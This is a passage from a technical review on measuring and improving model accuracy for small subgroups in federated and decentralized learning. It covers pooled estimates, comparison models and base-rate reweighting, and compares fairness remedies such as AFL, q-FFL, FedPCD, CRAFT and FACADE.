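Sometimes there are no more test items to collect. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses an example of 5,000 diabetes patients. Of these, 2,689 are women, 620 are women over 80, and only six are Hispanic women over 80. Dividing the patients by sex, age and race gives 32 groups, eight of which have fewer than ten members.

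Statisticians can estimate such a group's accuracy more reliably by combining its own score with information from the others. In the simplest version, the estimate lies between the group's score $Z_g$ and the overall mean $\bar{Z}$:

$$\hat{A}_g = \bar{Z} + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \text{SE}_g^2}\,(Z_g - \bar{Z})$$

The evaluator estimates $\tau$, the standard deviation of the groups' true accuracies, from all the scores. Suppose $\tau$ is 5 points and the mean is 80%. A group with 50 test items that scores 66% gets an estimate of about 74%. With 1,000 items and the same score, the estimate would be about 67%.

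Herlihy and colleagues propose a regression that uses more information than the mean. It predicts a group's result by adding separate effects for sex, age, race and medical factors such as earlier hospital visits, plus an effect for that exact combination. A penalty keeps the effects small unless the data support larger ones. With no penalty, the method returns the original scores, and with a very large one, it gives every group the same estimate.

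In tests on diabetes data, the regression was much more accurate than scoring each group separately when groups had 25 or fewer members. Its 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time and were up to 20% narrower. Two simpler methods that pull scores towards the mean were about as accurate, but the researchers knew of no standard way to calculate intervals for them.

*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea to several organizations that evaluate the same model, much as in federated learning. For example, one hospital's results for older women can help another estimate its own. The hospitals don't need to exchange records, because the method uses only each group's mean result and size at each hospital, together with an estimate of how much individual results vary. In the paper's experiments, adding data from even one other organization improved the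 estimates. However, the method protects privacy less than a secure total does, because it needs each hospital's figures separately.

All these methods can hide real gaps. They reduce the typical error across groups by assuming that a small group is probably like the rest, which is wrong for a neglected minority. If a group of ten really has 40% accuracy and scores exactly that, the formula above would give about 75%. The raw score and its interval should therefore appear beside the pooled estimate.

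A wide interval also doesn't show that the groups are equal. Herlihy and colleagues detected no difference between groups in the share of readmitted patients their model missed, but they concluded that their samples were too small to tell whether the groups differed.

### Testing whether the minority's data are harder

After ruling out noise, the evaluator can train comparison models to find the source of a gap. In their work on census data, Chang and Shokri used the first two kinds listed in the table.

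| Comparison model | What a result can show |
|---|---|
| Trained on the minority's data alone | If it is more accurate for the minority than the shared model, joining the network costs the group accuracy |
| Trained on everyone's pooled data | If the gap is just as large, federated training is not the cause |
| Trained with equal group sizes | If the gap disappears, the minority's data are not harder in themselves |

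Suppose a shared model has 60% accuracy for a minority and 80% for the majority. If a model trained only on the minority's data reaches 68%, the shared model is missing patterns that can be learned from those data. If the minority's own model reaches only 50%, the group benefits from joining the network, but it may still be getting less accuracy than it could. Training the shared model with equal group sizes helps to show whether it is. If both groups then reached 75%, that would point to the minority's small share of the data as the cause of the gap. A gap that stayed at 20 points would suggest a harder task, unreliable labels or inputs that leave out something important.

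Pooling the data is usually impossible in a real network. A developer can get the model that pooled training would produce, without moving any records, by running FedAvg with each client taking one gradient step on all its data between averages. This works only if every client takes part and can handle the communication.

In the rotated-image experiment, upside-down images reached 63.80% accuracy in the equal-size control (16:16), which rules out difficulty as the reason for the minority's low accuracy at 30:2. The remaining explanations are that the smaller group had less weight in training and that it had less data. Its nodes held about 3,100 images at 30:2, compared with 25,000 at 16:16. Biswas and colleagues also trained FACADE on the same images, and its results help separate the effects of weight and data. Between the 16:16 and 30:2 splits, minority accuracy fell by 9.7 points with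 FACADE and by 25.0 with Epidemic Learning. Some loss may be unavoidable with so few images, but roughly 15 of the 25 points depended on how the method used them.

Hospitals can't create more patients for a rare scanner, so they would have to equalize group sizes by leaving out majority data. Accuracy will then probably fall for everyone, and the evaluator should check whether it falls to the same level for each group. The evaluator must also choose training settings with equal care for each group, because a badly tuned comparison model could make a neglected group look like a difficult one.

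### When the best possible model still has a gap

Accuracy may differ between groups even when the test sets are large, the data represent the population, and no model could predict better for any group. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues therefore argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) that equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness when data accurately reflect a world with real disparities. If poverty or poor access to care makes a disease more common in one group, the best achievable accuracy for that group will usually change too.

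Suppose patients' records show only whether they are at low or high risk of a disease. In both groups, 10% of low-risk patients and 60% of high-risk patients have it. The most accurate model predicts "no disease" for all low-risk patients, which is right 90% of the time, and "disease" for all high-risk patients, which is right 60% of the time.

| | Low-risk patients | High-risk patients | Have the disease | Best possible accuracy | Cases found |
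|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 10% | 15% | 87% | 40% |
| Group B | 50% | 50% | 35% | 75% | 86% |

The model treats any two patients with the same record identically, yet its accuracy is 12 points lower for group B. It also violates equalized odds, since it finds 86% of the cases in group B but only 40% in group A. No model using these records can be more than 75% accurate for group B, so the only way to equalize accuracy is to make the model worse for group A. Equal accuracy could also hide a problem, since a model with 75% accuracy for both groups would be as accurate as possible for B but 12 points less accurate than it could be for A.

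To test whether such a difference explains a gap, Pfohl and colleagues reweight the whole population to resemble one group in some respect, then compare the population's accuracy with that group's. If the evaluator reweights the population to match group B's half-and-half mix of risks, the population's accuracy becomes 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75%. This is the same as group B's, so the different mix of risks explains the whole gap.

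The right variable to reweight depends on how the groups differ. In the example, patients with the same record have the same risk whatever their group, so matching the records is enough. If the disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both, matching the rate of disease works, as long as the model doesn't use group membership. When the same disease looks different in the two groups, as with two brands of scanner, neither matching records nor matching disease rates is enough in general. Simulations with 20,000 test cases each confirmed these patterns. In census data from California, matching people's recorded characteristics explained much of the gap between racial and ethnic groups in predicting income, but generally not the gap in predicting who had public health insurance.

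Reweighting can also hide real neglect of a minority, and Pfohl and colleagues warn that it may mislead when a model fits the data badly. The 30:2 network would be an extreme case. Only the minority has upside-down images, so reweighting the population to match the minority would select only the minority's own images. Both accuracies would then be 39%, and the gap would seem fully explained. An evaluator should use the comparison models first and reweight only after ruling out poor training.

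### When the records leave people out

Everything so far assumes that the test data represent the people the model will serve. If they don't, both the plain comparison and the reweighted one can be wrong. In one simulation by Pfohl and colleagues, for example, the data include 80% of the people without the condition in each group, but 50% of those with the condition in one group and only 25% in the other, as might happen if the second group had less access to testing.

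Suppose that 30% of each group really have the condition, and the model has no information that distinguishes them from the rest. The records show the condition in only 21% of the first group and 12% of the second, because some cases are missing. The most accurate model predicts "no condition" for everyone. Tested on the records, it is right 79% of the time for the first group and 88% for the second, so it seems to serve the second group better, although more of that group's cases are missing. Tested against who really has the condition, it is right 70% of the time for both groups.

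A larger sample of the same records would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. To correct it, the evaluator needs outside knowledge of who is missing and why, or a separate sample in which everyone was tested. In a federated network, likely sources of such errors include people who never enrolled and differences in which patients hospitals test.

### Why an explained gap still matters

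Group results are still informative despite the argument from base rates. In the example, a quarter of group B's patients get a wrong prediction, compared with 13% of group A's, and these errors affect them whatever the cause. Herlihy and colleagues make the same point about speech recognition. If a system does worse for some speakers because their recordings are noisier, knowing the cause doesn't reduce the harm, but it suggests a remedy, such as better noise removal.

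The best possible accuracy also depends on what the hospital measures. A blood test that separated sick from healthy patients within the high-risk category could raise accuracy for both groups, and would help group B more because half its members are in that category. Seeing the gap would lead someone to look for such a test.

The argument also has limits. Pfohl and colleagues mostly analyse ideal models with unlimited data and yes-or-no outcomes, and they assume that predicting accurately for each group is consistent with treating it fairly. A model is least likely to be ideal for a small minority in a federated network. Pfohl and colleagues recommend using reweighted comparisons alongside ordinary group results. Lum and colleagues treat a large difference as a reason to investigate, and warn that a small one doesn't prove a system is fair.

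### Questions to settle before measuring

An evaluator can avoid some of these difficulties when designing the test. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) presents the design choices as a series of questions. The right-hand column applies these questions to federated and decentralized networks.

| Question | In a network of participants |
|---|---|
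| What is the goal? | To establish whether a gap exists, or to find its cause |
| Who designs and runs the evaluation? | The developer, the participants or an outside auditor, who may have less access |
| When does it happen? | Before the model is put into use, or afterwards |
| Which system or component does it cover? | The shared model alone, or also each hospital's image preparation |
| Where does it take place? | On stored test data, or in the clinic with the staff who use the results |
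| Which groups matter? | Participants, types of equipment, groups of people, and combinations of these |
| Which other factors could affect the results? | Differences in age, disease severity or image quality between hospitals |
| Where do the test data come from? | An existing benchmark, or records that represent current patients |

Barocas and colleagues describe three ways of handling the other factors. The first is to use data that reflect real conditions, which shows the gap people will experience but not its cause. The second is to hold a factor constant, for instance by testing only good-quality scans. This makes the cause clearer but would miss a gap that appears only on poor scans. The third is to test each group across a range of conditions, which is the most conclusive but needs the most data.

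They also distinguish exploratory evaluations, which look for possible problems, from confirmatory ones, which test a hypothesis stated in advance. Most well-known evaluations of this kind are exploratory, because ruling out other explanations is so hard. A network can use both. It might first search all its hospitals for weak results, then collect new test data to check one specific suspicion, such as lower accuracy on a certain scanner. If accuracy is around 80%, the network needs about 1,000 independent test items from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true five-point gap, and about 300 from each for a ten-point gap.

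## Testing whether a remedy helps the minority group

When training causes a gap, the developer can change what training minimizes, how the server combines the clients' updates, or how much of the model the groups share. Any of these changes can improve a fairness score without helping the people it was meant to help. The evaluator therefore has to compare each group's accuracy with and without the remedy, and understand how the remedy works to see where it might fail.

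### Minimax training and q-FFL

Agnostic federated learning (AFL), which dates from 2019, replaces FedAvg's fixed client weights with the worst possible ones:

$$\min_w\ \max_{v}\ \sum_k v_k F_k(w)$$

Here $F_k$ is the average loss on client $k$'s data, and the weights $v_k$ are non-negative and add up to one. A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, so with no further limits on the weights, the inner maximum is the highest loss of any client. In practice, the server gradually shifts weight towards clients with high losses.

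In the earlier one-parameter example, where the majority's best value is 0 and the minority's is 1, AFL would give $w = 1/2$ however small the minority is. But the highest loss may belong to a client whose data no model could learn, perhaps because many of its labels are wrong. Improving other clients, whose losses are already lower, then does not improve AFL's objective. An evaluator should find out which client has the highest loss and test whether its data are simply harder to learn.

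q-FFL, the method of Li, Sanjabi and colleagues, is less drastic. It raises each client's loss to a power:

$$\min_w\ \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\frac{F_k(w)^{q+1}}{q+1}$$

Differentiating this gives client $k$'s gradient a weight of $\frac{n_k}{n}F_k^q$, which is its usual FedAvg weight times its loss to the power $q$. Naseer and Shoaib's failed reweighting used dataset size instead of loss. Suppose one client holds 15/16 of the data and has a loss of 0.5, while the other holds 1/16 and has a loss of 2. With $q = 0$, the smaller client gets 6% of the total weight. With $q = 1$ it gets 21%, with $q = 2$ it gets 52%, and with $q = 5$ it gets 99%.

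As the small client's loss falls, its weight falls too, so training settles on a compromise. Kharaghani and colleagues point out that $q = 0$ gives FedAvg and a very large $q$ gives AFL. The results for the one-parameter example with a minority share of 1/16 are below.

| $q$ | Best shared value | Majority's loss | Minority's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (FedAvg) | 0.063 | 0.004 | 0.879 | 0.059 |
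| 1 | 0.288 | 0.083 | 0.506 | 0.110 |
| 5 | 0.439 | 0.193 | 0.315 | 0.200 |
| Very large (AFL) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Every increase in $q$ helps the minority and raises the average loss, so a developer who tuned $q$ for the best average would end up with FedAvg.

### Penalizing differences between clients

A developer can also add a penalty for unequal losses. One version that Kharaghani and colleagues tested minimizes

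$$F(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(F_k(w) - F(w)\big)^2$$

where $F$ is the unweighted mean of the clients' losses and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Differentiating shows that this is another form of reweighting, in which each client's gradient is multiplied by $1 + \lambda(F_k - F)$ before averaging. For two clients with losses of 0.5 and 2, the mean is 1.25. At $\lambda = 1$ the multipliers are 0.25 and 1.75, and at $\lambda = 2$ they are −0.5 and 2.5.

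With a negative multiplier, training raises the better-served client's loss. A strong enough penalty therefore makes levelling down part of the objective. q-FFL can't do this, because its weights are never negative.

Kharaghani and colleagues propose penalizing differences between the clients' gradients instead of their losses. On CIFAR-100, divided unevenly among 100 clients ($\alpha = 0.1$), the exact version of this penalty raised average accuracy from FedAvg's 66.7% to 70.8% and cut the variance across clients from 0.96 to 0.77. The penalty on losses changed accuracy by less than a point. But clients with equal gradients can still have very different losses. The results also give only the average and the variance, so they don't show how much the worst-served clients gained.

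### Correcting the server's update

*FedPCD* and *CRAFT* keep the usual objective but correct the server's update in each round. A client's update conflicts with the server's when their inner product is negative, which means that applying the server's update tends to raise that client's loss. FedAvg produces such conflicts when a majority outweighs a minority.

The method in *FedPCD* starts from FedAvg's average update $g_0$ and finds the closest direction $d$ that makes at least some progress for every client:

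$$\min_d\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert d - g_0\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_k \cdot d \ge \tau \ \text{ for every client } k$$

Here $g_k$ is client $k$'s update, $\tau$ is the minimum progress, and the server has scaled $g_0$ and every $g_k$ to length one. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.1, the average has an inner product of −0.2 with one client's update, and all the other clients meet the minimum. The server adds 0.3 times that client's update to the average, which raises the inner product to 0.1. If the other clients still meet the minimum, no further correction is needed, and the new direction is about 17 degrees from the average. When every client already meets the minimum, the server applies the average unchanged.

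*CRAFT* starts from the previous round's update instead. It fixes the new update's inner product with each client's update at a target proportional to the client's data, and solves the problem separately for each layer of the network. This guarantees a small client some progress, but less than a large one. Giving all clients the same target produced higher average accuracy than proportional targets in five of six tests.

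These corrections have limits that an evaluator should know about:

- They guarantee a direction, not a result. As *FedPCD* acknowledges, a client's loss can still rise if the step is too long, and nothing is guaranteed about its accuracy.
- They can't reconcile updates that point in exactly opposite directions, as the two groups' updates do in the one-parameter example. The model needs enough parameters to serve both groups.
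- They protect clients, so a group of patients within each hospital gets no protection of its own.
- The server has to see each client's update separately, which rules out ordinary secure aggregation.

Only clients that train in a round send an update, so the server in *FedPCD* also stores the latest update from every client that took part in the previous ten rounds. These stored updates mattered more than the minimum. With ten of 100 clients training per round on very uneven CIFAR-10 data ($\alpha = 0.01$), accuracy for the worst-served tenth of clients was 29.9% with FedAvg and 58.0% with the full method. It fell to 29.7% when the stored updates were removed, but only to 57.6% when they were kept and $\tau$ was set to 0, which only forbids conflicts.

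### A separate head for each group

FACADE, the decentralized method of Biswas and colleagues, lets groups share most of a model. The model has a common core and $k$ alternative versions of its last layers, called heads. For CIFAR-10, the head is just the final layer. All nodes start with the same core and $k$ heads, and no node is given a group label. Each round then goes as follows.

1. The network draws new random neighbours for every node, four each in the experiments.
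2. Each node receives from every neighbour a core, the one head that the neighbour last trained, and that head's number.
3. The node averages all the cores with its own. It averages heads only with others of the same number.
4. It tries the averaged core with each of the $k$ heads on a batch of its own training data and picks the head with the lowest loss.
5. It trains the core and the chosen head together for several steps.
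6. It sends both to its neighbours, along with the head's number.

(The published formula for step 4 minimizes the gradient of the loss, but the text makes clear that the loss itself is meant.)

Nodes with similar data tend to pick the same head, and their training makes it fit their data better, so they pick it again. Once the groups have separated, the minority's head never mixes with the majority's. All nodes still train the core, which matters for a group with few images of its own. FACADE reduced the gap in the 30:2 network from 33 points to 13 this way. It adds only one number to each message, but that number can reveal which nodes belong to a small group.

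### The wrong number of heads

The developer has to choose $k$ without seeing the data. To test how much a wrong guess matters, Biswas and colleagues varied the number of heads from one to five in the network described earlier, which has groups of 20, 10 and 2 nodes.

With one head, FACADE is the same as Epidemic Learning, and the two-node group's accuracy never exceeded 40.75%. With two heads, two of the groups tended to share a head. Three heads gave the best results for the two smaller groups, and four or five did almost as well, usually because several heads specialized in the same group, often the largest. It is therefore safer to use too many heads than too few. These figures are the highest accuracies reached during training, so final accuracies may be lower.

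The groups also have to settle on separate heads. In a successful run, the two minority nodes had settled on a head after 18 rounds, and every group had after about 42 of the 1,200 rounds. In some other runs, one head became better than the others early on, and nodes from different groups all picked it. The other heads received no training, so they never caught up. Biswas and colleagues call such failures rare, without giving a rate, but found them more likely when group sizes were very unequal. In the worst case, performance falls to the level of Epidemic Learning. Failures are less likely with careful tuning or a short first phase in which all heads share the same parameters. If these measures don't work, Biswas and colleagues recommend changing the random seed.

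A test that leaves out the failed runs overstates how well the method works for a small group, though changing the seed is reasonable for a developer who needs one good model. Some failures are also hard to notice. An unused head is easy to spot, but if the majority splits between two heads while two smaller groups share the third, every head is in use, and only the accuracy of each group would reveal the problem.

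The case for FACADE rests on its measured results, because its convergence proof does not cover the experiments. Biswas and colleagues prove that each group's model converges if the heads start fairly close to the best ones and the smallest group's share of the nodes is at least $\log(nB)/B$, for $n$ nodes and batches of $B$ images. The experiments use 32 nodes and batches of eight, so that share would have to be at least 69%, which is impossible for the smallest of several groups. A share of 1/16 would require batches of about 134 images.

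### Comparing remedies on the same data

Few papers test many remedies under the same conditions. *FedPCD* compares its method with ten others on three image datasets. All methods used the same five random seeds, and each seed fixed the data split, starting model and sequence of participating clients. The table shows some of the results for CIFAR-10 in the hardest setting, where labels are spread very unevenly across clients ($\alpha = 0.01$) and five of 100 clients train per round. FedLF is an earlier method that corrects updates layer by layer.

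| Method | Average accuracy | Worst tenth of clients | Standard deviation across clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 48.1% | 18.7% | 19.6 points |
| AFL | 26.8% | 7.2% | 18.5 points |
| q-FFL | 50.6% | 24.0% | 17.2 points |
| CRAFT | 65.1% | 32.0% | 15.5 points |
| FedLF | 65.6% | 38.6% | 13.0 points |
| FedPCD (best of six settings) | 71.9% | 52.9% | 10.1 points |

AFL trains for the worst-served client, but accuracy for its worst tenth of clients was much lower than FedAvg's, and its worst client scored 0.0%, although its standard deviation was slightly lower. AFL probably failed because the server receives losses from only five of the hundred clients per round, which is too little information to tell which client is worst off. AFL did help on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, where accuracy for the worst tenth rose from 30.5% to 44.7% with ten clients per round.

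On CIFAR-100, several methods besides AFL had a low spread, and so looked even-handed, only because their accuracy stayed near 10%. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and five clients per round, no method raised accuracy for the worst tenth above 3%.

*FedPCD* reports that its method has the best accuracy for the worst tenth in 17 of 18 settings. However, that count uses the best of six values of $\tau$ in each setting, while the other methods had one choice per dataset. With $\tau$ fixed at 0.02, the method still leads in 15 of the 18, so its advantage is real but slightly smaller than reported.

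### Large percentages and weak competitors

*CRAFT*, from May 2026, reports that on CIFAR-10 it improved accuracy for the worst tenth of clients by 221.5% over the next-best method, FedLF. Their accuracy was 14.9% with FedLF and 47.9% with CRAFT. That 33-point gain is large, but the 221.5% figure is so high mainly because FedLF's accuracy was so low, as the paper's other results show.

| Data | Next-best method | CRAFT | Gain in points | Relative gain |
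|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 14.9% | 47.9% | 33.0 | 221.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.8% | 13.7% | 12.9 | About 1,600% |
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 40.8% | 47.4% | 6.6 | 16.2% |

The relative gain on CIFAR-100 is seven times as large as on CIFAR-10, even though the gain in points is less than half as large. AFL scored zero for the worst tenth on CIFAR-10, so the relative gain over AFL would be infinite. Reporting the gain in points alongside both accuracies avoids this problem.

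The result also depends on how the competing methods are run. To save computation, *CRAFT* ran FedLF and similar methods without their memory of absent clients. *FedPCD* gave FedLF ten rounds of memory, and FedLF then beat CRAFT for the worst tenth in all four of the more uneven CIFAR-10 settings, though CRAFT stayed ahead on CIFAR-100. The two papers used different models and numbers of clients, so memory may not be the only reason. But FedPCD's own method lost 28 points without memory, so a comparison that omits it probably understates how well FedLF can perform.

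Small test sets distort these figures too. *CRAFT* divided CIFAR-10 among 1,000 clients, some with only 20 images, and kept a fifth of each client's images for testing, so clients had 10 to 12 test images on average and some had only four. Even if the model's accuracy were 80.6%, its average, for every client, the lowest tenth of scores would average below 60% by chance. The model's true accuracy for the worst-served clients is probably higher than the measured 47.9%, but chance can't explain the 33-point difference between the methods.

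### Choosing the settings and the stopping round

Most remedies have at least one setting to tune, and all require the developer to choose a round at which to stop. If the developer makes these choices by average accuracy, the remedy is tuned for the average even if the final report lists every group. In *FedPCD*'s tests on CIFAR-10 with $\alpha = 0.1$ and five clients per round, CRAFT had higher average accuracy than FedLF (72.5% against 71.0%) but lower accuracy for the worst tenth of clients (52.0% against 54.2%). Someone choosing by the average would therefore pick the method that was worse for those clients. *FedPCD* reports each competitor's best-performing settings without defining "best", so readers can't tell which accuracy figure was used to choose them.

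The stopping round caused a similar problem in a real hospital network. In *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis*, Hindawi, Szubstarski and colleagues (2025) trained a model to outline lesions on brain scans from three sites. They ran FedAvg for 50 rounds, with one pass over the local data in each. In the table, sensitivity is the share of lesions the model found.

| Site | Scans for training and validation | Test scans | Dice | Sensitivity |
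|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 105 | 44 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| B | 247 | 78 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| C | 28 | 10 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

Most of the improvement in the loss came in the first 10 to 15 rounds. Training beyond 50 rounds improved results at some sites and worsened them at others. The researchers' system kept only the final round's model, so they couldn't choose an earlier one. They settled on 50 rounds as a compromise between the sites.

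The mean Dice score over all test scans could have hidden that compromise. Site C, the smallest site, has only 10 of the 132 scans, so a rise of 0.013 at Site B would offset a fall of 0.10 at Site C. A rule that stopped training only when this mean stopped rising could therefore let Site C's results get steadily worse. Tracking each site separately, as Hindawi and colleagues did, shows the conflict.

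Site C's own score is imprecise, though, because it comes from ten test scans. Its standard deviation of 0.16 gives a 95% interval from about 0.55 to 0.77, so a dip in one round may be due to chance. The developer should look for a decline that lasts over several saved rounds before acting on it.

The study also shows why each site needs its own model for comparison. At Site A, a model trained only on local scans scored 0.88, clearly better than the shared model's 0.80, although the shared model found slightly more of the lesions. The other two sites had no local models, partly because training them takes expertise that not every hospital has. So nobody knows whether Site C, which had the fewest scans and the lowest score, gained or lost by joining.

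### A short test procedure

1. Before training, fix the groups, the smallest gain for the minority that would be worth having, and the largest loss that any other group may suffer.
2. Divide each group's data into training, validation and test parts, keeping all of one person's records together.
3. Train the ordinary method and the remedy with the same seeds, data and starting model. Try equally many settings for each, and leave features such as memory switched on. Where possible, also train a model on the minority's data alone.
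4. Save the model at regular intervals and score every saved version on each group's validation data. Choose the settings and the round with the highest worst-group accuracy, among those that keep every other group within the agreed loss.
5. For a method with several heads, record which head each node uses, repeat the test with one head more and one fewer, and count the runs that fail to settle.
6. Use the test data once, at the end. For every group, report accuracy before and after, the difference in points, and an interval that covers both the test sample and the variation between seeds.
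7. Accept the remedy only if the interval for the minority's gain lies above zero, the gain is as large as step 1 requires, and no other group loses more than the limit. If the interval is too wide to tell, collect more minority test data before trying another remedy.
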